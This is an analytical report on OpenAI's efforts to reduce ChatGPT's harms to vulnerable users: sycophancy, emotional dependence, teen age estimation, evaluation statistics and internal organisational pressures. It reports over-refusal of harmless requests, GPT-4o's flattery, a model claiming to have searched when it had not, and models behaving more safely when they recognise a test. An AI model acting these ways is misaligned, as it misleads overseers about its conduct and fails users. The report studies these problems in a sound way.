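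The method depends on accurate notes. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI's summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT respond too cautiously to someone who had been describing a film, and that person couldn't correct the note without knowing it existed.

Safety summaries also cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they don't address the delusions behind the emails that Altman received in March 2025. It is fairly easy to record that a user said they want to die, but calling someone's theory a delusion would require the same difficult judgment as a classifier for flattery. The summaries would also be a poor fit for emotional dependence, because OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time. Keeping them longer might reveal slower changes, but the company would also hold descriptions of people's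 worst moments for longer.

### Users who wanted the old model back

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. After users protested, OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). The people most attached to GPT-4o, a flattering model, could therefore pay to keep using it for another six months.

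OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because subscribers wanted more time to move their work, especially creative work, to another model and because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. On 29 January 2026 it gave 15 days' notice that it would permanently retire the model, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That share was bound to be small, since most people use ChatGPT without paying and could not choose the model. On a service with 800 million users, 0.1% would be 800,000 people.

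More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o, and one woman told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry, according to *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026). *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users tried to build substitutes.

These objections can have causes other than dependence. A novelist, for example, may write better with one model than with another. For people who do depend on the chatbot, losing it can cause the kind of distress that the fix is meant to prevent, as happened with Replika's users years earlier. A company can reduce that distress by retiring a model slowly, but in the meantime other people keep using a model that may be harming them.

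User opposition also affected how OpenAI designed the replacements. The company says feedback about GPT-4o directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. On 22 January 2026 it changed GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make the model more conversational, and on 10 February it made the model's tone "more measured and grounded". In March it reduced unnecessary caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant, then cut teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…" that encourage people to keep talking. Warmth differs from sycophancy, but users reward both, so a company that trains a model to be warmer has to check each time that it hasn't also made it more flattering.

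### Disagreement about the right behaviour

Engineers can't train a model to meet a standard the company hasn't chosen. OpenAI did not extend the self-harm guidance in its Model Spec to signs of delusion and mania until 27 October 2025, more than three weeks after the update meant to handle them. Under the new text, the model should acknowledge a person's feelings without reinforcing false or harmful ideas. Another new section discouraged language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot, even when they regard it as a companion.

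Those rules leave open how much an adult should be free to choose. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* says people should be able to use its tools as they want "within very broad bounds of safety". In mid-October 2025, Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could again act like a friend for users who wanted that. He said adults would also be able to have erotic conversations with it.

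OpenAI's own advisers on well-being unanimously opposed the planned "adult mode" at a meeting in January 2026, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. They warned that sexual conversations could encourage people to become emotionally attached to the chatbot, according to NDTV's *OpenAI delays ChatGPT adult mode amid concerns over suicide cases*. OpenAI postponed the feature indefinitely but said it was still coming.

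Better data would settle only part of this dispute. Suppose both sides agreed that one user in 200 would become dependent. Some would still say that the other 199 should not lose a legal pleasure, and others would say that a company shouldn't sell a product it expects to harm thousands of people. OpenAI staff had a similar argument over Replika in 2020. Each time the company revisits the question, engineers may have to retrain and retest a model that met the previous standard.

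### Working out who is a child

OpenAI also had no reliable way to keep children out of adult mode. Most people agree that children need stronger protection than adults, so this part of the fix should have involved less argument over values, but it has still taken more than a year.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. It published separate principles for users under 18 that December and began estimating users' ages on 20 January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates age from how long an account has existed, when the person is usually active, how they use ChatGPT over time and the age they gave. If the estimate is under 18, ChatGPT restricts material such as gore, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, extreme dieting advice and romantic or violent role-play. OpenAI says it applies the same restrictions when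 it is unsure of someone's age.

The model misclassifies both minors and adults. In tests it classified about 12% of minors as adults, according to the Journal report that NDTV summarised. The Decoder reports that about 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week, so if the same rate applied to all of them, 12 million would get the adult version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults have been given the teenage version. They can correct this by sending a selfie or an official identity document to a company called Persona, but some resent having to provide more personal information because of the model's error. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona deletes the image or document within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age.

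OpenAI can miss fewer minors if it accepts wrongly restricting more adults, and vice versa. If a system strict enough to catch nearly every teenager wrongly restricted 5% of roughly 900 million adults, 45 million people would have to prove their age or use a chatbot meant for children. The 5% is hypothetical, but it illustrates why a company might tolerate missing some minors.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI combined its protections for teenagers in a new version of ChatGPT. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The new version also added parental alerts about eating disorders. The campaign group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts shortly before the launch and again afterwards.

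Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) found that the block on explicit sexual role-play worked but that several other protections often failed. To test age estimation, researchers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then wrote like young teenagers. They sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, mentioning puberty, middle school and lockers, and said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teenage version. A week may be too short for a system that relies partly on long-term patterns of use. Even so, a clear statement that a user is 13 should probably at least prompt an age check.

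The researchers also created more than a dozen teenage accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent's account received an alert. OpenAI objected that the testers hadn't waited long enough, because alerts start working only after accounts have been linked for several hours, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). Common Sense Media replied that it had linked some of the accounts for longer than that and still received no alerts.

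The objection weakens this result, because some of the accounts could not have produced an alert. But the group also ran much longer tests on two other linked accounts and received only four alerts in all. One alert before the launch came three days after the first message that warranted a crisis referral, and the linking period cannot explain a delay that long. The two alerts after the launch arrived within an hour of testing on those topics.

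The tests may offer another example of useful and harmful traits that are hard to separate. Before the launch, 28% of ChatGPT's replies to the most serious mental health prompts ended with a question, compared with 2% afterwards. Questions can draw a teenager into a longer conversation, so a company that wants to discourage dependence has reason to remove them. But asking "Are you safe right now?" can also help show how urgent the danger is. Common Sense Media cautions that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the teenage version may not have caused the drop.

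Reminders to take a break seemed to depend on the length of a single chat, a weakness like the one safety summaries are meant to address. Testers who sent nearly 400 prompts in three hours, spread over several chats, saw no reminders.

A teenager can also refuse to link accounts with a parent, or unlink them later, and the parent then gets no alerts. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* adds that parental controls on social media have failed to help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. Age estimation could protect teenagers whose parents don't use the controls, which makes its errors more serious.

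### Harm that happens slowly and in private

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her mother knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and thought job hunting was the cause, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). After her death, someone would have had to read her chats to connect it with the chatbot.

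A company sees what users write but rarely learns what happens to them afterward. If someone stops writing about suicide, they may have recovered, moved to another chatbot or died, and the company's records look the same in each case. Engineers therefore can't easily compare users' outcomes under the old model and the new one. They have to ask experts whether the new model's replies look better, and hope that better replies lead to fewer deaths.

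That kind of judgment takes time to develop. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts for the October 2025 update, and more than 80 helped build MentalHealthBench. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says most earlier tests focused on emergencies. Starting there was sensible, but it left less evidence about ordinary conversations with anxious or lonely people, where dependence is more likely to develop unnoticed.

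Emotional dependence is also difficult to address because its long-term effects take time to observe. GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, and OpenAI retired the original version in February 2026. A six-month study started at launch would have ended at about the time the model was retired. Its findings might still apply to the next model, but researchers would have to show that the two behaved alike.

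The trusted-contact feature that OpenAI launched in 2026 could help people whose distress nobody else knows about. But Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported that someone in crisis might struggle to set it up, and people who are well have little reason to look for it.

### Other companies' apps and open models

OpenAI retired GPT-4o only from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that the retired models would remain available through its API, which other businesses pay to use so they can build the models into their own apps. A companion app could therefore keep offering GPT-4o to people who had become attached to it, possibly with weaker protections. For example, OpenAI's age estimation runs on ChatGPT's consumer plans, so an app that uses the API has to find its own way to identify children.

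AI companies have good reasons to keep an old model in the API, since a replacement could break software that a business may have spent months testing with that model. O'Brien and colleagues predicted in 2023 that such customers would make companies less willing to withdraw models. But OpenAI still controls GPT-4o, and can withdraw it entirely or refuse to serve it to a particular app.

OpenAI can fix ChatGPT with a rollback, a new system prompt or a stricter classifier because every message passes through computers it controls. A company gives up that control when it releases an open model, meaning one whose files anyone can download and run. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, designed for people to run and customise on their own computers or through a hosting provider. OpenAI can publish a corrected version and ask hosting providers to use it, but copies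 of the old one will keep working, and their owners can retrain them, including to remove safeguards.

The same independence has advantages. Nobody can make a downloaded model more flattering overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or take it away from someone who relies on it. Conversations can stay on the user's own computer. Outside researchers can spend as long as they like studying the exact model people use, which would make a six-month study of dependence easier to run.

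The developer of an open-weight model has to find problems before release, because it can't count on correcting them later. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models before it had its tests for emotional reliance and delusion. It could use what it learned from those tests to improve GPT-5 Instant for everyone on ChatGPT that October. If the gpt-oss models had the same weaknesses, each person running a copy would have had to find and fix them separately.

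## How can anyone tell whether a fix worked?

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI announced that its latest update to ChatGPT had reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. Better replies may help the people who read them, but the announcement included no figures on what happened to users afterwards.

Researchers can look for an improvement in several places, from the model's replies to a user's life months later.

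| Evidence | How researchers collect it | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted tests | Give the old and new models the same prepared conversations and grade the replies | Whether replies to those conversations improved | Prepared conversations may not resemble real ones |
| Expert ratings | Ask clinicians to judge replies from both models | Whether replies meet a professional standard | Experts disagree, and they read slowly |
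| Comparison of user groups | Give the new version to a random group of users and the old one to another | Whether the new version caused a difference | Short comparisons miss slow harms |
| Prevalence in real traffic | Label samples of real conversations before and after the change | How often the harm appears in ordinary use | Labelling errors can swamp a rare harm |
| Outcomes in users' lives | Survey or follow users for months | Whether people are better off | It takes a long time, and people drop out |

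OpenAI's October results came from scripted tests, expert ratings and real traffic, and the three gave noticeably different answers.

### OpenAI's before-and-after results

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to sensitive conversations, describing signs of distress and what good and bad replies look like. Outside mental health experts reviewed the guides. OpenAI then used the guides to train the model and to grade it. The table gives the results OpenAI published for each type of conversation.

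| | Fall in bad replies in real traffic | Fall in bad replies, as rated by clinicians | Replies that followed the guides in automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | GPT-5 of August 2025 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 of August 2025 |
| Psychosis, mania and related problems | 65% | 39% | Rose from 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | Rose from 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | Rose from 50% to 97% |

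The clinicians saw the smallest improvement, even though they were comparing the update with GPT-4o, an older and more flattering model. On emotional reliance, the failure rate in the automated test fell from 50% to 3%, a 94% reduction, while the clinicians found a 42% reduction. Differences in the conversations may explain some of the gap. But the automated test also applied the guides that OpenAI had used in training, and a model can learn to follow those guides without giving responses that a psychiatrist would approve of. The clinicians' ratings therefore probably deserve more weight, even though OpenAI recruited them and some members of the same network had written ideal replies for the company.

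The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies were bad, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians' agreement was only about halfway between chance and complete agreement. No automated grader can be much more reliable than the human judgments it imitates.

The figures for real traffic are closest to what users experience, but they are relative. A 65% reduction could mean that bad replies fell from 10% to 3.5% of the total, or from 1% to 0.35%, and OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates. The figures also don't show that fewer users were in distress. OpenAI gave no earlier figure to compare with its estimate that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and it warned that later measurements may not be comparable because it keeps refining its methods. It could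 solve that problem by keeping an old sample of conversations and relabelling it with each new method, but it would have to store some very private chats for longer.

OpenAI chose a new set of long conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on them, which still allows up to one failure in twenty.

OpenAI again used scripted tests for the safety summaries it announced in May 2026, which carry warning signs from one chat to the next. It reported that safe replies across separate conversations improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. It also reported that training the model to connect warning signs within one long conversation improved safe replies by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI again gave no starting rates, so a 50%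 improvement could mean a rise from 30% safe replies to 45%, which would still be alarming, or from 60% to 90%.

### How many users a comparison needs

OpenAI says it relies on difficult scripted tests partly because the real conversations are so rare. A standard calculation shows how much rarity matters. Suppose a company gives a new model to one random group of users and keeps another group on the old one, hoping to detect a fall in prevalence from 0.07% to 0.035%. The number of users it needs in each group is:

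*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.0007 and *p*₂ is 0.00035. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the models are the same, and the 0.84 gives the company an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The company would need about 67,000 users in each group. It would expect to find about 47 affected people in one group and 23 or 24 in the other, so its conclusion would depend on about 70 people.

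That assumes perfect labels. Suppose the company uses a detector that catches 90% of affected people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The false alarms would be almost equally common in both groups and would obscure the difference between them. The company would then need about 1.7 million users in each group, 25 times as many as with perfect labels. If skilled reviewers checked every flag and made no mistakes, about 75,000 users per group would be enough, and the reviewers would have to read about 1,600 flags.

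OpenAI has enough users for any of these designs, but a companion app with 100,000 users or a university laboratory does not. Changes in serious outcomes are even harder to detect. If 1 user in 10,000 went to hospital over a year and a fix halved that rate, researchers would have to follow about 470,000 people in each group for that year to detect the difference.

A company that believes its new model is safer may be unwilling to keep many people on the old one for comparison. It can instead release the new model to everyone and compare the figures before and after, but then the result is also affected by other changes around the same time, such as students returning to school, the news getting worse, or the company launching another feature.

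### What outside testers found

Outside testers agreed that the newer models were safer. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI to study emotional use also found a significant improvement when it tested the new model on simulated mental health crises. The laboratory found that the model still responded poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

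An improved model can still be unsafe. On 23 October 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) credited ChatGPT with better safeguards but still rated it "High Risk" and advised teenagers not to use it for mental health advice. Four weeks later, a wider assessment by Common Sense Media (2025) and Stanford's Brainstorm Lab found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI consistently failed to recognise mental health conditions that affect about 20% of young people, even though the chatbots had recently improved at handling explicit talk of suicide. The ratings judged whether ChatGPT was good enough for a teenager, while the comparison with GPT-4o measured only whether it had improved.

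Common Sense Media evaluated one fix, ChatGPT for Teens, directly by sending the same prompts before and after its launch in August 2026. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific type of professional or a general medical service. The table shows what ChatGPT included in its replies to those 201 prompts.

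| | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Common Sense Media called ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests showed that its protections worked. The group wanted ChatGPT to offer a crisis resource in response to at least 95% of prompts about the most severe harms. ChatGPT fell below that rate for suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating.

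The results are stronger evidence that ChatGPT fell short than that it got worse. The drop from 77% to 74% is about six prompts, which could easily be chance. The drop in hotlines, about 20 prompts, is harder to attribute to chance, though a change in the underlying model could explain it. Common Sense Media also didn't measure how often its raters agreed.

The averages hide large changes in both directions. ChatGPT named a hotline in 63% of replies about depression before the launch and 3% afterwards, while for substance use the share rose from 4% to 58%. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a study of four chatbot products, found a similar pattern after one update to Gemini, which left the overall failure rate roughly unchanged but made some harms more common and others less common. A company that reports a single safety score can miss these changes.

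There is also some disagreement about what counts as progress. A test that counts hotlines doesn't measure the specific advice that Vasan, the Stanford psychiatrist, had praised in GPT-5. Common Sense Media's clinical reviewers judged much of the advice sound, and in some areas better than before the launch. But a good reply can include both specific advice and a phone number, and referrals to specific professionals also fell.

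OpenAI rejected the findings and told Fried (2026, *Not safe for kids*) that its own larger-scale data showed more hotline information reaching users under 18 during the same period. Both sides could be right, because the total could rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT, or if ChatGPT gave hotlines to teenagers who didn't need them, even while it gave them less often to those who did. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how often ChatGPT gave a hotline in conversations that called for one.

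OpenAI also said that estimating a user's age can take up to two weeks. If so, Common Sense Media's seven-day test of adult accounts was too short, but a 13-year-old could also spend two weeks without the full teenage protections. OpenAI says such users get some extra safeguards in the meantime.

Common Sense Media is only partly independent of the companies whose products it assesses. It takes money from OpenAI and other such companies, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). It also showed OpenAI a draft, though the company had no say over the rating. The verdict was severe, so it is hard to argue that the funding bought leniency.

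### Testing for harms that experts define differently

Testing is easier when nearly everyone agrees on the right reply, as they do when a child asks for help planning violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes a test in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence. Eight of ten popular chatbots were willing to help, and only Claude reliably discouraged them.

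The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of New Zealand and France's campaign against terrorist content online, has tested 11 chatbots on an earlier stage of the path to violence. In its benchmark, Elevate, a simulated user talks to a chatbot over several turns. In some scenarios the user looks for information about extremism, and testers check whether the chatbot recognises when to hold back. In others the user airs a grievance, and the chatbot must avoid escalating it into an ideology. Mackenzie Rice, who works on the project, says in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) that most earlier tests looked at practical help with attacks and neglected the effect on a person's motives.

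The foundation and its partner, Digital Public Square, based the simulated messages on research into real extremists' online activity. A panel, including people who help others leave extremist movements, checked whether the messages were realistic. In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice planned to compare AI judges with human ones and treat the experts' verdicts as the standard.

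Even the experts disagreed about how much risk a chatbot should tolerate from someone who may only be venting. A chatbot therefore fails a scenario if most judges fail it, so a narrow majority counts the same as a unanimous vote. A later fix could turn many narrow failures into narrow passes and look like a major improvement, even though few judges had changed their minds. Publishing the split for each scenario would show how small the change was.

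The Elevate benchmark can show which chatbots respond better, and the foundation could repeat it after a company changes its model. But a simulated user can't become violent or calm down, so it can't measure whether better replies prevent attacks.

### Models that recognise a test

A chatbot may also behave better in a test than it does with the public. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. It labeled between 98.9% and 100% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The tests often had obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

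Those tests covered mathematics, coding and deceptive behaviour, so a realistic mental health conversation might be harder to spot. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. But recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned being tested also refused more requests and earned inflated safety scores. In other experiments, researchers altered a model's internal representation of being tested and changed how often it complied with harmful requests.

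The bias can also go in the opposite direction. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents that write software, warns that an agent may take more risks if it thinks the test measures how well it completes the task, and may refuse even tasks it could do safely if it thinks the test measures safety.

Williams and colleagues propose testing new models on real conversations, a method they call deployment simulation. They take conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and the researchers use the results to forecast how often each will occur after release. Once the model is released, they check the forecast against real traffic. They tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5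 models.

The method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where its frequency changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual tests, built from conversations that had previously produced bad replies, were right in 7, about as good as chance.

The way companies select difficult conversations may explain part of that weakness. Suppose two models each fail in 5% of conversations, but in different ones. A test built from the first model's failures would make the second look almost perfect, though users would be no safer with it. OpenAI chose the conversations in its October 2025 tests because they were likely to produce bad replies. A jump from 27% to 92% on such a test is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the measured fall in real traffic is stronger evidence.

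Deployment simulation predicted that one behaviour, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched, would be 21 times rarer than it turned out to be. Averaged over all 20 behaviours in one release, its forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change. The method also examines only the model's next reply, not how the user responds, so it could miss a model that writes an acceptable reply in each sampled conversation but encourages dependence over months.

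Outsiders can also use the method, but less accurately. When the researchers replaced OpenAI's private data with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, they correctly predicted about 64% of the time which of two models would behave better.

### Refusing harmless requests

Testers need harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, as do the engineers who train classifiers. The most useful harmless requests resemble dangerous ones, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing a suicide scene. If a fix reduces dangerous replies but makes the system refuse the nurse's question, it shifts some of the harm to other users.

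A fix can cause subtler harm than a refusal. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT offered crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, although the psychiatrists thought none of the prompts called for them. The group worries that teenagers who see such referrals constantly will stop reading them. A company that measured success by how many users received crisis information would count those 27 replies as progress.

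A test's scoring rules can also hide refusals. *V³AST-Bench* calculates its safety score without counting the harmless tasks that an agent refuses, and acknowledges that a high-scoring agent may therefore not be useful. Someone reading only the score might choose an agent that refuses most of its work.

OpenAI checked whether safety summaries made ordinary conversations worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them. That is reassuring for most people, but the summaries should affect very few conversations, so this comparison would almost certainly miss mistaken summaries if they spoiled only 1 conversation in 10,000. The company would learn more by testing the summaries with people whose earlier chats only sounded dangerous, such as the screenwriter whose film plot ended up in one.

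### Users who go elsewhere

A harm can also seem to shrink because the people it affects have left. OpenAI estimated that the most emotionally attached users made up 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly total. If a new model felt colder and 30% of them moved to a companion app, that share would fall to about 0.105%. OpenAI could then report a 30% reduction even if no one had become less dependent. Some of those who left would be worse off if the other app had weaker safeguards.

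There are signs that this happens, but nobody has measured how often. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff in October 2025 that the safer version was failing to connect with users. Some people tried to build their own substitutes for GPT-4o after OpenAI retired it, and some users banned from large platforms have moved to uncensored companion sites.

People can also move between parts of the same product. Sexualised images became much rarer on Grok's public account in January 2026, but Reuters reporters could still make them in the private chatbot. Anyone who counted only public images would have overestimated how well the restrictions worked.

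A company that randomly assigns users to the old or new model can detect some of this movement if it keeps counting everyone who started. Medical researchers do the same when they include patients who stop taking a drug, a practice called intention-to-treat analysis. If heavily attached users leave the new model at twice the rate they leave the old one, the company knows that results from the remaining users make the new model look better than it is. To find out whether those who left are better or worse off, it would have to contact them, and people who left because they felt watched are unlikely to agree to a follow-up survey.

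## What inside a company slows its response?

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a study linking the heaviest use of ChatGPT with the most dependence. The study gave OpenAI's safety researchers the idea of nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. The reminder needed no new model, so engineers could probably have built it within weeks. ChatGPT began showing "gentle reminders" on 4 August, more than four months after the study came out, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT* (2025).

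### Who could insist on a break reminder

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to push the product team for the idea, but not that anyone formally rejected it. Three employees said some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The suggestion "fell by the wayside" until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected.

The doubters had a point, since the trial couldn't establish that long use caused the harm. But weak evidence is a better reason to put off a costly change than a cheap one that the company could reverse in an afternoon. OpenAI could also have used the reminders to get better evidence. Suppose it had shown them to a random half of its heaviest users and surveyed everyone a month later. Chance alone would have decided who saw the reminders, so a clear difference between the halves would probably have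 been due to them. If the reminders affected people only by shortening their use, OpenAI could also have estimated the effect of the time itself:

effect of one hour a day = difference in dependence score ÷ difference in hours a day

For example, if the group with reminders used ChatGPT for 0.2 hours less each day and scored 0.1 points lower on dependence, each daily hour of use would add about half a point. Researchers call this an encouragement design. OpenAI was already running random comparisons like this to choose between versions of its models.

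The safety researchers could propose a feature, but they needed the product team to build it. The Model Behavior team objected to the flattering update of April 2025, but managers released it anyway. Employees who wanted to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge user could only urge the company's leaders to do so. In all three cases, people who recognised a problem lacked the power to act on it. These cases are known because they ended badly. Nobody writes about it when a manager rightly overrules an overcautious adviser, so the cases can't show how often the advisers were right.

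Indifference among other staff doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, gave an internal presentation on making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. Afterwards, colleagues said at lunch or on Slack how much the work mattered, and some described relatives' experiences and offered to help. Such goodwill can bring in volunteers, but it doesn't make another team prioritize a feature.

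### Daily users as a target

OpenAI began as a research organisation and had little interest in counting users. In early 2023 it hired an audience measurement company to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. OpenAI then hired thousands of people, many of them from large technology companies that compete for users' attention. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

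OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company wants to help users reach their goals and also watches whether they return, because "that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". When it launched the break reminders, OpenAI said it didn't measure success by time spent or aim to hold people's attention.

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT each day, so that means at least 10 million more.

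The goal is compatible with OpenAI's statement about time. Someone who asks one question and someone who talks for nine hours each count as one daily user, so a break reminder that ends a long session doesn't lower the count if the person comes back the next day. But some people come back daily because they depend on the chatbot, and a daily count can't separate them from people who find it useful. A change that makes ChatGPT a little less flattering may lose some of both. A manager deciding whether to approve such a change would have to weigh the target, which every employee had seen, against a harm that few people had measured.

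Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report that anyone weakened a safeguard to reach the 5% target. OpenAI has since made decisions that probably lost it users, such as retiring GPT-4o despite a petition and postponing erotic conversations. So the target is better evidence that decisions were made under pressure than that any particular decision was bad. OpenAI could reduce that pressure by separately tracking growth among users who show signs of dependence and leaving it out of the goal. Its classifiers can already estimate such dependence.

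Advertising could make the conflict sharper. A subscriber who talks for an extra hour uses more of OpenAI's computing power without paying more, but someone on a free plan who does so gives the company more chances to show advertisements. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who spent two years helping to shape OpenAI's pricing and early safety policies, resigned in early 2026 over the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT, according to *The Safety Exodus*. OpenAI's statement of August 2025 predates the advertisements, so it can't show whether staff now feel more pressure to keep people talking.

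### Departures and the merger of safety with research

Heidecke left OpenAI in July 2026 after two years in charge of safety systems. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that the company had put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent head. The company had now moved its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years.

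Other senior people left at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who had been there less than a year; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Joshua Achiam. Achiam had run the Mission Alignment team until OpenAI disbanded it in February, then became chief futurist and resigned a few days before the news about Heidecke, according to Gizmodo. Earlier departures were from a different group, the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that this group had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16. That is one former employee's estimate, and the group mostly studied future systems rather than harm to ChatGPT's users.

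Staff departures slow a company's response when knowledge leaves with them. OpenAI staff had argued over Replika in 2020, yet five years later Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, described the strange emails about ChatGPT as a sign of "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". Kwon may have meant the delusions, which were newer than users' attachment. But Steven Adler, who remembered the Replika users' distress, no longer worked at OpenAI. If the company had kept track of that episode, it might already have been looking for attachment.

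The effect of Heidecke's exit is harder to see. Heidecke's team had produced the first estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or strong attachment. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August and MentalHealthBench in September, so the work evidently continued, although much of it must have begun before July. A loss of experience would be more likely to show when the company faces a new kind of harm.

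In a memo quoted by WIRED, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained the merger by saying that demands on safety were growing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and release cycles had become much shorter. A separate safety team that receives a nearly finished model has little time to test it and even less to change it. Safety staff who work alongside the researchers can influence training from the start. Early influence matters most for sycophancy and emotional dependence, which companies can fix only by changing how the model behaves. A merged team might also have brought OpenAI's research on emotional reliance into its launch tests sooner.

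*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a blog post, argues against the merger because of its reporting lines. Safety teams now report to Glaese, who reports to Chen, who is also responsible for producing new models. If a safety manager wants to delay a release, the dispute goes to someone who would be held responsible for the delay. Under separate leadership, the dispute would have to go to the chief executive or the board, who could at least hear both sides.

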